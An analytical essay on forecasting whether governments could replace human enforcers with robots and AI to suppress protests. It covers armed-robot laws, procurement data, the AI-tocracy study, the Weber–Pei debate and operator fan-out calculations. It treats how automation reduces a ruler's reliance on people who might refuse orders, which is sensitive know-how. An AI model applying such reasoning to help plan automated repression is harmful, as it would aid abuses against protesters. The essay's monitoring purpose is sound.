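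General industrial plans are even weaker signs. China's 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs to 2030, makes robotics and embodied AI (AI built into machines that move and act) strategic priorities, but robots are also useful in factories and hospitals. Figures for police technology are only slightly more specific. The Straits Times repeats an estimate that spending on public security IT rose from 10.8 billion yuan in 2015 to 25.5 billion in 2025, about 9 per cent a year. This covers much more than robots, and it grew only somewhat faster than China's economy, which roughly doubled in money terms over the decade. A budget line for unmanned crowd control, with a deadline and an office responsible for meeting it, would be a stronger sign than either.

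### Laws for and against armed police machines

A law that lets police arm machines suggests that someone intends to use them. A ban makes their use less likely, but it may also show that legislators have begun to think the threat is real. San Francisco approved such a policy and then banned it within days.

A 2021 California law requires local boards to approve police use of military equipment, so the San Francisco police department's robots came before the city's Board of Supervisors in late 2022. The draft policy would have allowed the police to arm robots and kill with them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called this "a spectacularly dangerous idea". The supervisors approved the policy but reversed themselves a week later, voting unanimously for a temporary ban, according to The Robot Report. A forecaster who had updated heavily on the first vote would have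 had to reverse that update almost immediately.

The approval law also gives outsiders a warning they would not otherwise get. In October 2026, San Francisco's police asked for wider powers to fly drones, including for "public safety response" and community outreach. The draft policy prohibited random general surveillance and the tracking of activities protected by the First Amendment, such as protests. CalMatters reports that the police commission declined to add a warrant requirement and sent the policy to labour negotiations. Officers there can apparently still bargain over the terms of drone use.

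Attempts at a wider ban have moved slowly. Massachusetts legislators have filed such bills in every session since 2017, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette. The Legislature's *Bill H.5444* would make it a crime to make, sell, possess or operate an armed robot or drone, punishable by up to five years in prison. Its definition of a weapon includes chemical irritants and kinetic projectiles, so it would cover a drone that drops tear gas. The House voted 155 to 1 in favour, according to Mondaq's *Massachusetts Advances Framework For Responsible Use Of Robotics*. In June 2026, the bill was before a Senate committee, and the formal session was due to end on 31 July. It probably missed that deadline, because Guariglia (2026) wrote in a 30 November EFF post, *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that there were still no laws protecting Americans from armed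 police drones and robots.

Even this strict bill exempts the operations of the state's National Guard, which governors tend to call on when the police can't control unrest. It also lets the police use robots in emergencies that involve an imminent threat, and a frightened government can describe a large protest that way.

California's legislature went further in 2024, when both chambers unanimously passed a ban on armed robots with no exception for police. Boston Dynamics, a robot manufacturer, sponsored the bill, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing in a message reported by Police Magazine (2024) that officers sometimes need remotely operated robots to use less-lethal force against barricaded armed suspects. The veto is weak evidence of any plan to automate repression, because confronting one gunman is very different from dispersing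 a crowd, but it left police free to arm robots for other purposes.

Several other proposals would leave room for level 3 even if they passed:

- A New York City Council bill would stop the city's police from arming robots, but CBS News notes that it doesn't apply to drones.
- A New York State bill would restrict civilians and exempt the police. Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* contrasts this with a proposal in Montana that would include local police.
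- The proposal in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *‘Robots with guns’* (2026) would stop Atlanta's police from acquiring autonomous weapons. They could apparently still buy an armed drone that a person steers.
- In January 2026, negotiators in Congress wrote a provision to stop the Department of Homeland Security from arming long-range drones. Small drones, which are better suited to flying over a crowd, would fall outside it. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long-range drones* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard, which was buying the long-range models, had shared no plans to arm them.

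In June 2026, EFF argued that an effective ban must cover both drones and robots, prohibit less-lethal as well as deadly force, and stop the police from buying armed machines. The ban on less-lethal force matters most for forecasting, because a government can disperse a crowd with tear gas and rubber bullets. A rule like San Francisco's, which forbids only killing, would not keep a city from reaching level 3.

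Laws that permit armed machines are harder to interpret as indicators. A Connecticut bill, reported in *Weaponized drones* (Kirkpatrick, 2017), proposed letting police use lethal force from drones. But police don't need a permissive law where nothing forbids the practice. The Policing Project points out that a lack of rules can also hurt supporters of armed robots, because an accident could cause a backlash against all police robots. A law that specifies who may authorise force and requires training and reporting might therefore lead to regular use sooner than having no law would.

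Where no law applies, manufacturers decide how their drones can be used. Axon, a police equipment company, paused its work on taser drones for schools after a national backlash. Campus Guardian Angel, another company, planned trials in Georgia and Florida schools for autumn 2026, with drones that can ram an attacker or spray irritants. Adam Bry, who runs Skydio, a large supplier of police drones, said it was misguided for a company to ban uses it dislikes. He was answering a question about the military, but EFF takes this as a sign that Skydio won't restrict police either. A supplier's terms can change months before any law does, and forecasters can check them for free.

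Laws permitting or banning armed machines are weaker evidence in an autocracy, because a ruler can authorise the machines by secret order or ignore a ban. Police regulations on the use of force are more useful. For example, a rule stating who is responsible for injuries caused by a machine would suggest that officials expect such injuries.

### Training posts and exercises

New training posts show that a police force expects to use its machines regularly, but they don't always mean it will need fewer people. The Hong Kong Police Force's *Pilot Scheme for 'Operational Deployment of Drones'* requires a qualified remote pilot for every operation, with an official assessment for advanced flying. A force that trains another pilot for each new drone is adding enforcers. Stronger signs that it will need fewer would be a job advertisement for someone to supervise a whole fleet, or a unit with its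 own machines and authority to use force without riot officers beside it.

Exercises cost more than papers, and commanders learn from them whether the machines work. *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World* describes a brigade-level drill on the Tibetan Plateau in February 2026 in which a unit of the 77th Group Army combined soldiers with robots. The group army was the last major ground formation in China's Western Theatre Command, the military region facing India, to confirm that it used robot dogs. The Chinese army had begun to field them there in 2024. The Chinese state seems able to spread such machines across a large region in about two years once it decides to.

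However, these soldiers were preparing for a contested frontier, and the robots worked alongside them. Some of the robots were modified versions of a Unitree model. Unitree was one of six robotics companies that pledged in 2022 not to weaponise their products, but such a pledge evidently doesn't keep a supplier's machines out of an army's hands.

Exhibitions are easier to find than exercises, but they are weaker evidence. In *Intelligent unmanned counterterrorism equipment showcased at intl forum*, Fan and Sun (2026) reported for China's state-run Global Times that robot dogs with firearms were shown at a forum that October and that some of the new systems were already in operational use. Exhibitors want to impress customers, and a demonstration against a pretend terrorist is little evidence of how a machine would cope with 10,000 unarmed people.

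A forecaster assessing an exercise should look at who plays the opponent, how long the machines operate, and whether riot police stand ready behind them. The strongest sign would be an exercise in which commanders deliberately withdraw the riot police to find out whether the machines can manage alone, because that would rehearse the refusal test.

### What officials give as their reasons

Officials nearly always give mild reasons for buying police machines. The Hangzhou pilot is meant to take over repetitive traffic duties. Joe Chow, Hong Kong's police commissioner, told the South China Morning Post (*Hong Kong police chief vows technology push*) that technology could "save some manpower" in his force of 27,000 but could not replace human officers. After visiting a police exhibition, Zhao (2026) wrote in *Robotic dog plays officer* of the prospect of "fewer humans sent into danger". Wu Husheng,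 representing Du's university at the October forum, mentioned lower costs and the ability to work in swarms.

Police in any country might make these statements whether or not their government was heading for level 3, so the statements are very weak evidence that it is. A plan that mentioned loyalty, or the risk that officers might hesitate, would be stronger evidence.

Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, argue that rulers want autonomous weapons partly to depend less on soldiers who might one day challenge them. They expect Russia and China to pursue advanced military AI because their working-age populations are shrinking, they fear falling behind the United States, and totalitarian regimes see their own militaries as a threat. Autonomous systems would also give rulers more central control.

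The argument fits the long history of rulers guarding against their own armies, but Hill and Gerras infer the motive from incentives and cite no official who admits to it. Fear of a coup could also discourage automation, since automation can raise that risk, and a fearful ruler may prefer several rival human forces.

Remarks about robots' obedience often come from journalists. TechRadar writes that militaries and police forces want robots partly because they "won't refuse an order", but doesn't attribute this to any official. The headline of the South China Morning Post's *Meet China’s RoboCop* (2016) describes AnBot, a Chinese security robot, as one that doesn't "second-guess commands". A human-rights observer in the article worried that the authorities might abuse such obedience. A forecaster should count such a remark as a stated motive only if it comes from someone with a say in the project.

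If officials don't mention doubts about soldiers' loyalty, that is only weak evidence that a programme won't lead to level 3. A ruler who announced that he was buying robots because his soldiers might not shoot would insult them while he still needed them. Suppose officials admit this motive in 5 per cent of the programmes that lead to level 3 and in 0.5 per cent of the others. An admission would then multiply the odds that a programme leads to level 3 by ten, while the absence of one would lower them by less than 5 per cent. These figures are invented, but any realistic ones would be similarly lopsided. Admissions are more likely to appear in leaked speeches or in journals that officers write for each other than in a public plan.

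The design of a system may reveal more than the reasons officials give for it, because different worries call for different machines.

| Main worry | Design that would address it | People who could still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries to officers | A remotely operated machine for each dangerous task | About as many as before, now at screens |
| Cost or a shortage of recruits | Machines that one person can supervise in groups | Fewer, with no special effort to choose loyal ones |
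| Hesitation or refusal | Central control, and no need for a person to approve each use of force | Very few, chosen for loyalty |

Du's system resembles the one in the last row, since one AI system coordinates the machines and there is no human enforcer in the square who could hold back. The reported motive is different. Security experts cited by Kyunghyang Shinmun thought the approach could help the authorities avoid bloodshed and politically damaging crackdowns like past ones that did society lasting harm. The setting also fits the loyalty motive poorly, because troops sent to Taipei from the mainland would be outsiders to the crowd. On Barany's account of who refuses, they should be less likely to hold back than soldiers facing their own neighbours.

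A benign motive for automating, such as a shortage of recruits, is only partly reassuring. The government still ends up needing fewer people, and a later ruler can use the machines for other purposes, including repression.

### How often plans fail, and what progress would look like

There seems to be no systematic count of how many plans for police robots lead to deployment. The cases above suggest that most have little effect for years. San Francisco's permission for lethal robots lasted a week, and Axon paused its taser drone. AnBot's developers said in 2016 that it would patrol banks, airports and schools, and that it could seize suspects with a clamp and shock them, yet a decade later the Hangzhou robot was issuing polite warnings. Attempts to ban such robots have also stalled. Massachusetts legislators have proposed bills for nine years without passing one, and California's governor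 vetoed another. In any given year, the safest forecast is that neither plans to deploy these robots nor attempts to ban them will succeed.

These cases are a biased sample, though. Most come from the United States, where residents can object at public hearings. China's secrecy could hide successes as well as failures, and its army fielded robot dogs across a whole region quite quickly. As a starting guess, a forecaster might give a published plan for armed police machines a 10% chance of leading to regular use within five years, and a lone research paper a 1% chance. Even regular use would fall well short of level 3.

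Those guesses should rise when an idea moves from one institution to another. For Du's scenario, the first step would be a trial with real machines and people playing the crowd. Next might come an Armed Police request for bids to supply the blocking units. An order for mobile barriers would be much stronger evidence than an order for camera drones, because ordinary police work has many uses for the drones but few for a fleet of barriers. Written rules on who approves an arrest would follow, and then repeated exercises in more than one city. If Du's university has produced only more simulations by 2029, the forecaster should treat the 2026 paper as an academic exercise and lower the estimate.

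## Reading police numbers against robot purchases

A government that acts on its plans has to spend money on people or machines, so a forecaster can track how many enforcers and how many enforcement machines each country has. Neither count means much alone, because police numbers fall for many ordinary reasons and police forces buy robots that they hardly use. Comparing them can at least rule out some explanations. For example, if a force loses 10,000 officers in a year when it buys three robots, the robots have not replaced the officers.

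### Counting the enforcers

The official number of police officers is the easiest figure to find, but it leaves out many people who take part in repression. A useful headcount covers six groups.

| Group | Where to look | Common fault |
|---|---|---|
| Official police | Yearbooks, budgets, job listings | Some figures count posts rather than people |
| Auxiliaries, who assist the police without full powers | City budgets, recruitment notices | National totals often omit them |
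| Paramilitaries | Defence and interior budgets | Governments move them between ministries |
| Militias | Estimates by journalists and researchers | Far more people belong than turn out |
| Contractors | Tenders for guards, company accounts | They appear as spending, not as staff |
| Foreign fighters | Reports of arrivals, captures and funerals | They appear in no domestic figure |

Even the first row needs care, because police numbers may count posts rather than officers. If a force has 100,000 posts and the ministry abolishes 15,000 vacant ones, the count falls by 15 per cent although nobody has left.

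Governments also move people from one agency to another. In 2016, Russia's government moved the interior troops and riot police from the Interior Ministry to a new National Guard. Anyone who followed only the ministry's numbers would have seen a large fall, even though the same people kept doing the same work. The best way to avoid this mistake is to choose the groups at the start and keep counting them, whichever agency employs them.

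For some groups, the error in estimates of their size is larger than the changes a forecaster would be looking for. Iran's Basij militia, for example, is estimated to have up to 700,000 active members. A 10% error in that figure would be 70,000 people, enough to hide a cut of 20,000.

Estimates of China's police numbers can depend heavily on which agency a forecaster counts. *Surveillance State* (Cheung, 2024), an interview with the political scientist Minxin Pei, reports that he drew his figures from local yearbooks and a police gazette. *The Sentinel State* (The Diplomat, 2024) gives his totals as about 2 million uniformed police and probably about 100,000 agents in the domestic security branch of the Ministry of Public Security. The Stasi, the East German secret police, had 91,000 full-time officers for a far smaller population, a ratio that would give China 8.4 million.

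Pei explains those numbers by saying that ordinary police and millions of informers do much of the watching. The numbers alone therefore don't show that technology has replaced more than 8 million secret police officers. Informers are not enforcers, since they report on people rather than arrest them, but a forecaster should still count them separately. If their number fell while surveillance stayed as tight, machines would be the most likely reason.

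A forecaster should also count separately the people trained and equipped to handle crowds, because level 3 concerns dispersing crowds and holding ground. A force that dismisses 10,000 traffic officers and hires 3,000 riot police has shrunk by 7,000, but it has 3,000 more people for the work that decides whether the ruler survives an uprising.

### Counting the machines

The purchase of a single police robot can produce a tender, a contract, a customs record, a delivery note and a press release. Forecasters who add these records together will count the same robot several times. If they rely on tenders alone, they will count robots that are never delivered.

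Dublin, Ohio, is a small example of how planned purchases can overstate deployment. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the city originally planned to pay the manufacturer Knightscope $238,440 for two patrol robots for two years. Knightscope never delivered the second, and the city withdrew the first after less than ten months. The plan called for four robot-years of service, and Dublin got about 0.8. The number of machines in service is therefore a better measure of current deployment than tenders and contracts, which are signs of what may be deployed later.

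*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial recognition and unrest in China, is the best model for finding the contracts. It matched almost three million contracts in the Chinese government's procurement database, covering 2013 to 2019, with a list of 7,837 companies that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other public security bodies. Starting from the suppliers makes sense because a tender can have a title as vague as "increase the capacity of its identity information collection system". The same method should work for makers of robot dogs, armed drones and mobile barriers.

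It has gaps, though. When a contract for surveillance cameras did not say how many were bought, the researchers inferred the number from the price. They also left contracts with the central and provincial governments out of their main analysis. In Xinjiang, where the government has carried out mass surveillance and detention of Uyghurs, the provincial government issued almost 40 per cent of the public security AI contracts, so a forecaster who searched only city tenders would miss many purchases there.

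OODA Loop's *China overhauls world's biggest surveillance network with advanced AI* summarises a Financial Times investigation based on interviews and more than a dozen procurement documents. The investigation found that local governments across China were installing AI systems to track people and predict unrest. So few documents can show what type of system cities want, but not how many have it running.

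When a country imports its equipment, the exporter's records may be easier to get than the buyer's. In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) collected data on world trade in surveillance AI and found that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely than other countries to import it, and especially likely to buy it from China after unrest at home. Ordinary customs figures are less useful for tracking robots, because the same code can cover police drones and farm drones.

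Totals for police technology spending don't separate robots from cameras and software, but they do set an upper limit on spending on robots. The Straits Times puts China's public security IT spending in 2025 at 25.5 billion yuan. That is about 12,750 yuan for each of the country's 2 million uniformed police, probably a small fraction of the cost of employing an officer. Spending on this scale can make officers more productive, but it could not pay for machines to replace a large part of the force.

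### Showpieces and fleets

Most police robots so far are specialist tools or showpieces. Bloomberg's *Boston Dynamic Robot Dogs Increasingly Used By Police Departments* (2025) reports Boston Dynamics' figure of roughly 2,000 of its four-legged Spot robots in operation worldwide. HuffPost Greece, which reprints much of the Bloomberg article, adds that most of the company's customers are industrial firms. More than 60 bomb squads and police tactical teams in the United States and Canada use Spot, but even Houston has only three, the Massachusetts State Police two and Las Vegas one. An officer steers the robot with a tablet during a hostage-taking or a chemical spill, so it makes the officer's job safer but doesn't replace the officer.

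US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports people, also plans to buy Spot robots. HuffPost Greece reports a budget of $1 million to $2 million and a price of about $75,000 each, enough for 13 to 26 robots. The budget has to cover accessories, though. Massachusetts paid about $250,000 per robot with add-ons, and at that price ICE could buy only four to eight. ICE wants the robots to inspect buildings and other dangerous places, but it still intends to send officers in afterward. The purchase is too small to affect how many people the agency needs.

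Security robots that patrol on their own come closer to replacing a person, but their record is poor. 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution Is Short Circuiting* presents a count of such robots in the United States by the nonprofit news outlet Proof News, whose reporters searched news articles and contacted contract holders. They found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. A forecaster who counted announcements would therefore get more than twice the number of programmes still running.

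Knightscope made most of the robots that cities and companies dropped. New York City tried one on the night shift at the Times Square subway station and let the pilot expire in 2024. The robot needed constant escorts, according to Inc. Russia. Dublin's robot identified no criminal incidents and led to no tickets or arrests. San Antonio's airport withdrew another in May 2026 because it could not travel in a straight line. Knightscope has since bought a company that supplies human guards, and its chief executive now recommends combining people with technology.

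The count probably misses deployments that made no news. It covers camera-carrying robots that watch car parks and stations, so it is weak evidence about drones built to disperse crowds, which don't have to notice a crime or find their way around a garage. It is still a reason to discount any announcement of patrol robots until the buyer renews the contract.

Nexwise's net-firing robot dog is harder to classify because The Straits Times reports sales to 30 Chinese cities but not how many machines were sold. The total could be 30 if each city bought one as a showpiece, or 3,000 if each bought a fleet of a hundred. The cities have used it on street patrols and at large public events, including the 2025 National Games. The reporter saw it at a police technology fair, during a visit to China organised by a Chinese association, and a company would be unlikely to mention its failures in that setting.

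Repeat orders are the best sign of a fleet, because a city that buys a second batch of robots has seen the first one work. Contracts for spare batteries and repairs also suggest daily use, as does a purchase large enough to keep some robots on the street while others charge. A single robot at a ceremony, with an officer beside it to answer questions, should count as zero until one of these signs appears.

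### Four combinations

Once both series exist, a country can fall into one of four boxes.

| | More machines in service | The same number or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer enforcers | Machines are replacing people, or a force that lacks recruits or money is buying what help it can | Budget cuts, ageing or emigration, with the ruler depending more on each person who stays |
| More enforcers | The government is adding machines to people, often after unrest | The government trusts people more, has given up on its machines, or is hiding new ones |

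The table uses machines in service because annual purchases can fall while the fleet is still growing. If a government buys 1,000 machines a year for three years and then 200 a year, purchases fall by 80 per cent, but the fleet keeps growing until the first machines wear out.

Most people would look for a fall in the number of enforcers combined with a rise in the number of machines. This combination deserves a closer look wherever it appears, but it is weak evidence by itself. If 40 per cent of the countries heading for level 3 showed it, and 25 per cent of the others, its likelihood ratio would be 1.6. These percentages are guesses, but the ratio can't be very high, because rich countries with ageing populations will often shrink their forces and buy equipment at the same time.

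A country could also reach level 3 while the number of enforcers was rising. A ruler might want people in reserve in case the machines fail, or might not dare to dismiss tens of thousands of armed men. A forecaster who waited for the headcount to fall could miss the event. When police numbers and robot purchases both rise, the type of machine matters more than the number of people. If a force adds ten thousand officers and a thousand drones, drones with cameras suggest that it wants more surveillance, while drones that drop tear gas may mean that the officers are becoming optional.

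The timing of purchases also matters. Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese cities bought more facial-recognition AI in the quarter after unrest, and that the increase faded in later quarters. A short burst of buying after a protest is therefore an ordinary reaction from a frightened government. Buying that continues for years after protests have stopped is more likely to be part of a plan.

When police numbers fall and no robots replace them, the ruler usually becomes easier to stop, as with the government that cut its riot police from 20,000 to 8,000. But if the force was too large to begin with, cutting people who never worked on crowds doesn't make the ruler easier to stop.

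A growing police force that buys fewer robots is the least worrying combination for this forecast, though it may be bad for protesters in the near term. The apparent drop in purchases may also be due to secrecy. If a government stops publishing its tenders for police robots, the forecaster should record the figure as missing rather than as zero.

### How many jobs the machines can explain

Suppose that over three years a force shrinks from 100,000 officers to 90,000 and buys 2,000 patrol machines. A week has 168 hours, so a post that needs someone day and night takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each. Leave, sickness and training bring this to about five. (Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a student project page on security robots, uses four.) If each machine takes over one such post completely, 2,000 machines can replace at most about 10,000 people, which is the number the force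 has lost.

The match assumes that the machines never stop. If each is available 40 per cent of the time, they cover an average of 800 posts, equivalent to 4,000 jobs, and something else must explain the other 6,000. Even 4,000 is a high estimate, because somebody on call has to fill the gap when a machine breaks down without warning, and the force also needs people to operate and maintain the fleet.

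Manufacturers and researchers sometimes claim that one machine replaces far more than five people. According to the state-funded Chinese study behind the tenfold figure in the South China Morning Post, a typical robot patrols 80 kilometres of streets and checks over 200 suspects a day. At ten officers per machine, 2,000 machines would replace 20,000 people, twice the number who left. But the study measured distance and identity checks. Officers on patrol also break up fights, take statements and detain people, and the force must still send someone to do that.

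Local figures can narrow the answer further. Suppose half the officers worked in districts that received machines, and that numbers there fell by 12 per cent (6,000 officers), against 8 per cent (4,000) elsewhere. If both halves would otherwise have shrunk at the same rate, the machines account for the extra 4 points, or 2,000 jobs. If the fall began before the machines arrived, they probably account for even less.

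The result also shows little about how much the ruler depends on the people who remain. If clearing the capital's main square takes 5,000 people and anyone in the force can do it, more than 95 per cent of the original 100,000 would have to refuse to prevent it. In a force of 90,000, just over 94.4 per cent would have to refuse. Replacing all 10,000 who left with patrol machines that can't help in the square would therefore still leave the ruler very slightly easier to stop.

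### Police hiring in Chinese cities that bought AI

*AI-tocracy* is the closest thing to a real version of this calculation. Beraja and colleagues compared Chinese prefectures (large administrative areas around a city) over time. They combined the procurement contracts with 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports.

The researchers first tested whether unrest led to purchases. A one-standard-deviation rise in unrest was followed by a rise of about 0.2 standard deviations in AI contracts the next quarter. Cities that expect trouble might both have more protests and buy more AI, so the researchers also used changes in the weather, which affect protest turnout but should not directly affect police budgets. This gave a larger estimate, between 0.35 and 0.38.

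Next, they examined whether the AI reduced unrest in weather that usually brings people out. Where the police had one standard deviation more AI, the rise in unrest in such weather was about a quarter smaller. Where there were also more cameras, it was about half as large. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other bodies outside public security made no such difference, so the result is unlikely to be explained by local government being more modern in general.

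The finding on police jobs is much less certain. *AI-tocracy* (2023) reports in its main text that hiring was significantly lower a year after a department bought AI. The estimate in its appendix is statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level. Each standard deviation of AI contracts was associated with a fall in hiring of 0.072 standard deviations, or about six fewer hires per prefecture, compared with an average of 59 a year. The 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 13 fewer hires to no change. The researchers did not use the weather to separate cause from coincidence for this result, so cities that were already moving money from staff to software could produce the same pattern.

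The figures also measure hiring, not headcount. They come from a website that lists police vacancies and whether departments filled them, so they leave out retirements and resignations. At 59 hires each, the 344 prefectures in the data would hire about 20,000 people a year. A force of 2 million in which people serve for 30 years needs about 67,000 recruits a year to stay the same size. Unless China's police were shrinking quickly, the listings probably omitted most of the hiring.

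The shift toward desk jobs is better established. Their share of new hires rose by four to five percentage points, which is significant at the 5 per cent level. In the average department, 14 of 32 hires were for desk jobs. Beraja and colleagues interpret this as AI replacing some patrol officers while creating work for people who analyse its output. On this evidence, facial recognition replaces a few enforcers and changes what others do. There is no sign that the cities could have dispersed a crowd with fewer people.

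When the researchers controlled for past police hiring, the effect of AI on unrest hardly changed. The AI therefore seems to have reduced unrest by helping to identify or deter protesters, not through changes in police hiring in the same cities. A count of officers would not reveal this effect. It fits the route that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which surveillance prevents the crowds that enforcers might refuse to confront.

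### Weber and Pei on China's police

Pei (2023) and Weber (2025) disagree about how much China's surveillance system needs people. Pei's *The Sentinel State* describes it as above all a labour-intensive project. Weber's Journal of Democracy essay, *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State*, argues that AI can reduce the Communist Party's reliance on human police and that the Party wants a system that needs very few people to run.

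Weber and Pei partly agree. Weber accepts Pei's point that intimidation works best when a person knocks on the door. He also accepts that robots do not yet check in person on dissidents, Tibetans and Uyghurs, and that Chinese police robots are allowed to identify suspicious behaviour but not to arrest anyone. Pei does not deny that technology helps. According to The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, he told the Financial Times that the older surveillance network reacts to events and is poor at detecting the intentions of people who are not already on a watch list.

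Pei and Weber disagree mainly about whether the human labour is permanently necessary or only a stage. Pei argues that the Party deliberately keeps several rival security agencies so that none can control what the leaders hear. This takes more people than having one agency. Weber replies that cameras and AI now give leaders a separate source of information that local officials have had no chance to distort. If he is right, the Party could eventually do without some of the rival agencies. But a leader who worries about disloyal police might well worry about the engineers who run the cameras too, and keep several systems for the same reason he kept several agencies.

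Weber's best evidence concerns office work. AI can search hundreds of thousands of cameras for a person in a green hoodie and suggest where to send patrols. The Decoder reports that a manager at Hikvision, a large Chinese camera maker, said police no longer have to review footage by hand. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible and fits the shift towards desk jobs, at least for now. If software takes over the searching as well as the watching, some of those desk jobs may disappear.

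Weber also describes enforcement that needs no one on the spot, such as an AI system that cancels a dissident's train tickets or stops her car from starting. Lenovo has introduced software in the cities of Yichang and Wuyishan that can carry out decisions rather than only suggest them, though Weber's example of its use against protesters is hypothetical. Remote enforcement of this kind could greatly reduce the number of people needed to keep someone away from the capital, but it would do much less against people who already live there and can walk to the square.

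His evidence for machines that replace officers on the street is thinner, consisting of a humanoid robot in Hangzhou, drones that follow protesters, and expectations about what robots will soon do. The New York Times' *China’s Security State Sells an A.I. Dream* reports a similar prediction by a researcher for the Ministry of Public Security, that robots could reduce the need for street patrols. Weber gives no series of police numbers, and Pei's totals cover only one point in time, so neither can show whether China's police are becoming less necessary.

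The two cases Weber uses to show the system's limits support Pei's view in the short run, because cameras did not prevent a crowd in either case. In 2022, thousands of people protested in several cities against the government's pandemic restrictions. Two years later, tens of thousands of students began cycling 65 kilometres at night from Zhengzhou to Kaifeng, mostly for fun. The authorities could watch the rides for weeks, but the rides' popularity still surprised them, and they abruptly banned them.

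Weber concludes that no number of robots, drones and cameras could contain the unrest if the Party failed to deliver prosperity. That goes further than his evidence, because the cameras in these cases could not use force. For now, Pei's account better describes China's system, and Weber's is a reasonable guess about where its leaders want to take it. A forecaster could start to test which account is right by tracking job listings for the officers who visit people on watch lists. If Weber is right, the number of these listings should fall first in cities with the newest systems.

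### Forces that shrink for other reasons

Budget cuts, recruitment shortfalls and ageing populations can reduce police numbers in a country that is buying machines for unrelated reasons. These declines are the most likely causes of a false alarm, especially because a force that is losing people has good reason to advertise its new technology.

In England and Wales, a reader comparing police numbers with equipment purchases in 2017 could have wrongly concluded that machines were replacing officers. Between 2010 and 2017, the government cut police budgets and the number of officers fell by about 20,000, or roughly a seventh. Forces bought body cameras and drones in the same years, but a body camera needs an officer to wear it, and the small drones of the time needed pilots. The government had found no substitute for the lost officers when it changed its policy in 2019, and it recruited about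 20,000 extra officers in under four years.

Recruitment shortfalls look much the same from outside. The Carnegie Mellon page gives vacancy rates of 10 to 30 per cent for American police forces but cites no source. Knightscope promoted New York's subway robot partly by noting that many police agencies were already struggling to recruit. If officers did have to escort the robot, it added to the staffing shortage it was meant to ease.

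Ageing can shrink a police force slowly and predictably. If most officers serve for 30 years, a force that hired heavily in the mid-1990s will lose many of them in the mid-2020s. A country with fewer young people each year will then struggle to replace them. A forecaster can calculate the expected fall from officers' ages and the size of the next generation, so only a much larger fall needs another explanation.

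The government's hiring efforts are the most useful thing to check. A force still wants people if it advertises 10,000 jobs and fills 4,000, lowers its entry standards, raises the retirement age or offers recruits more money. A force that turns away qualified applicants and closes posts in its riot units, with money left in its budget, has decided that it needs fewer people for that work. If it has also placed a second order for machines that can disperse a crowd, budget cuts and ageing are no longer good explanations for falling police numbers.

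A fall in police numbers caused by a shortage of money or recruits is a false alarm only if the government hires again when it can. In England and Wales, police numbers rose again when funding did. The warning sign would be riot units that stay small even after the budget recovers and young people apply.

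## Counting the people behind each machine

A force that replaces riot officers with machines still needs people to direct, repair and load them. The operator-to-machine ratio is the number of people controlling machines at a given moment divided by the number of machines in use. The full staffing ratio is the number of people needed to keep the machines in service across all shifts, including maintenance and analysis staff, divided by the number of machines. Manufacturers tend to advertise only how many machines one operator can control.

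A ruler who buys drones that each need a pilot has mostly moved his enforcers indoors, where they can still refuse orders. But if one person can run fifty drones, very few people are left who could refuse. The number of people needed per machine depends on what the machine is doing and whether anyone is trying to stop it, so a figure from a quiet day can be badly wrong for an uprising.

### How many machines one person can run

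Researchers who study how people work with robots call the number of machines one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derive it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a machine keeps working acceptably after its operator turns to something else. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to work out what the machine's situation is and give it new instructions. The formula is:

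machines per operator = neglect time / interaction time + 1

The 1 is the machine the operator is dealing with now. If each machine takes one minute of his time and can then run alone for nine minutes, he can attend to nine others before he has to return to the first.

*Fan-out*, by Olsen and Wood, instead divides the time a machine is active by the interaction time. The two versions give the same result if the machine keeps working while it receives instructions. If it stops and waits, only nine of the ten machines are working at any time.

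Suppose a police force wants 50 ground robots on constant duty around a government district. On a quiet night, each robot runs for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, so one operator can run ten. The force needs five operators on duty at all times, and covering each post around the clock takes five people, for a total of 25. If a hostile crowd blocks the robots, covers their cameras and pushes them over, the time each robot can run unattended (its neglect time) falls to one minute, and an operator can run only two robots.

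| | Quiet streets | Hostile crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Neglect time | 9 minutes | 1 minute |
| Interaction time | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| Machines per operator | 10 | 2 |
| Posts for 50 machines | 5 | 25 |
| Operators, all shifts | 25 | 125 |
| Maintainers | 10 | 10 |
| Full staffing ratio | 35/50 = 0.7 | 135/50 = 2.7 |

The force could truthfully claim ten robots per operator and still need almost four times as many staff when it mattered. It could fill all 25 posts for one night by calling in its 25 operators from every shift at once, but it could not keep this up for the thirty days in the definition of level 3.

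The same change would put the invented city over the limit. Its 600 drones needed only 60 operators because each operator ran ten. If each ran two, the city would need 300 operators, or 325 people with the engineers and commanders, which is more than 250, one twentieth of the original 5,000. To stay within the limit, each operator would have to run about 2.7 drones while the crowd was resisting.

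Olsen and Wood's experiments show how sharply fan-out can fall. Eight people at a time raced to search computer-generated mazes, each with 18 simulated robots available. When the share of the maze filled with obstacles rose from 22 to 35 per cent, the number of robots a person kept active fell from 9.09 to 5.11 for the most capable type. For the simplest type it fell from 1.84 to 1.46, a much smaller proportional drop. Higher speed also reduced fan-out. One type of robot had a fan-out of 4.44 at its slowest setting and 1.62 when it moved five times as fast, because it ran into trouble sooner.

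These robots never crashed or broke down, so people probably trusted them more than they would trust real ones. Trust matters because an operator who doubts a machine steps in early, which shortens its neglect time. Motivation mattered too. In the first trials, some participants collected their fee without trying hard, and fan-out rose once the researchers offered prizes. An operator who disliked his orders could also shirk, by looking after three machines when he could manage eight.

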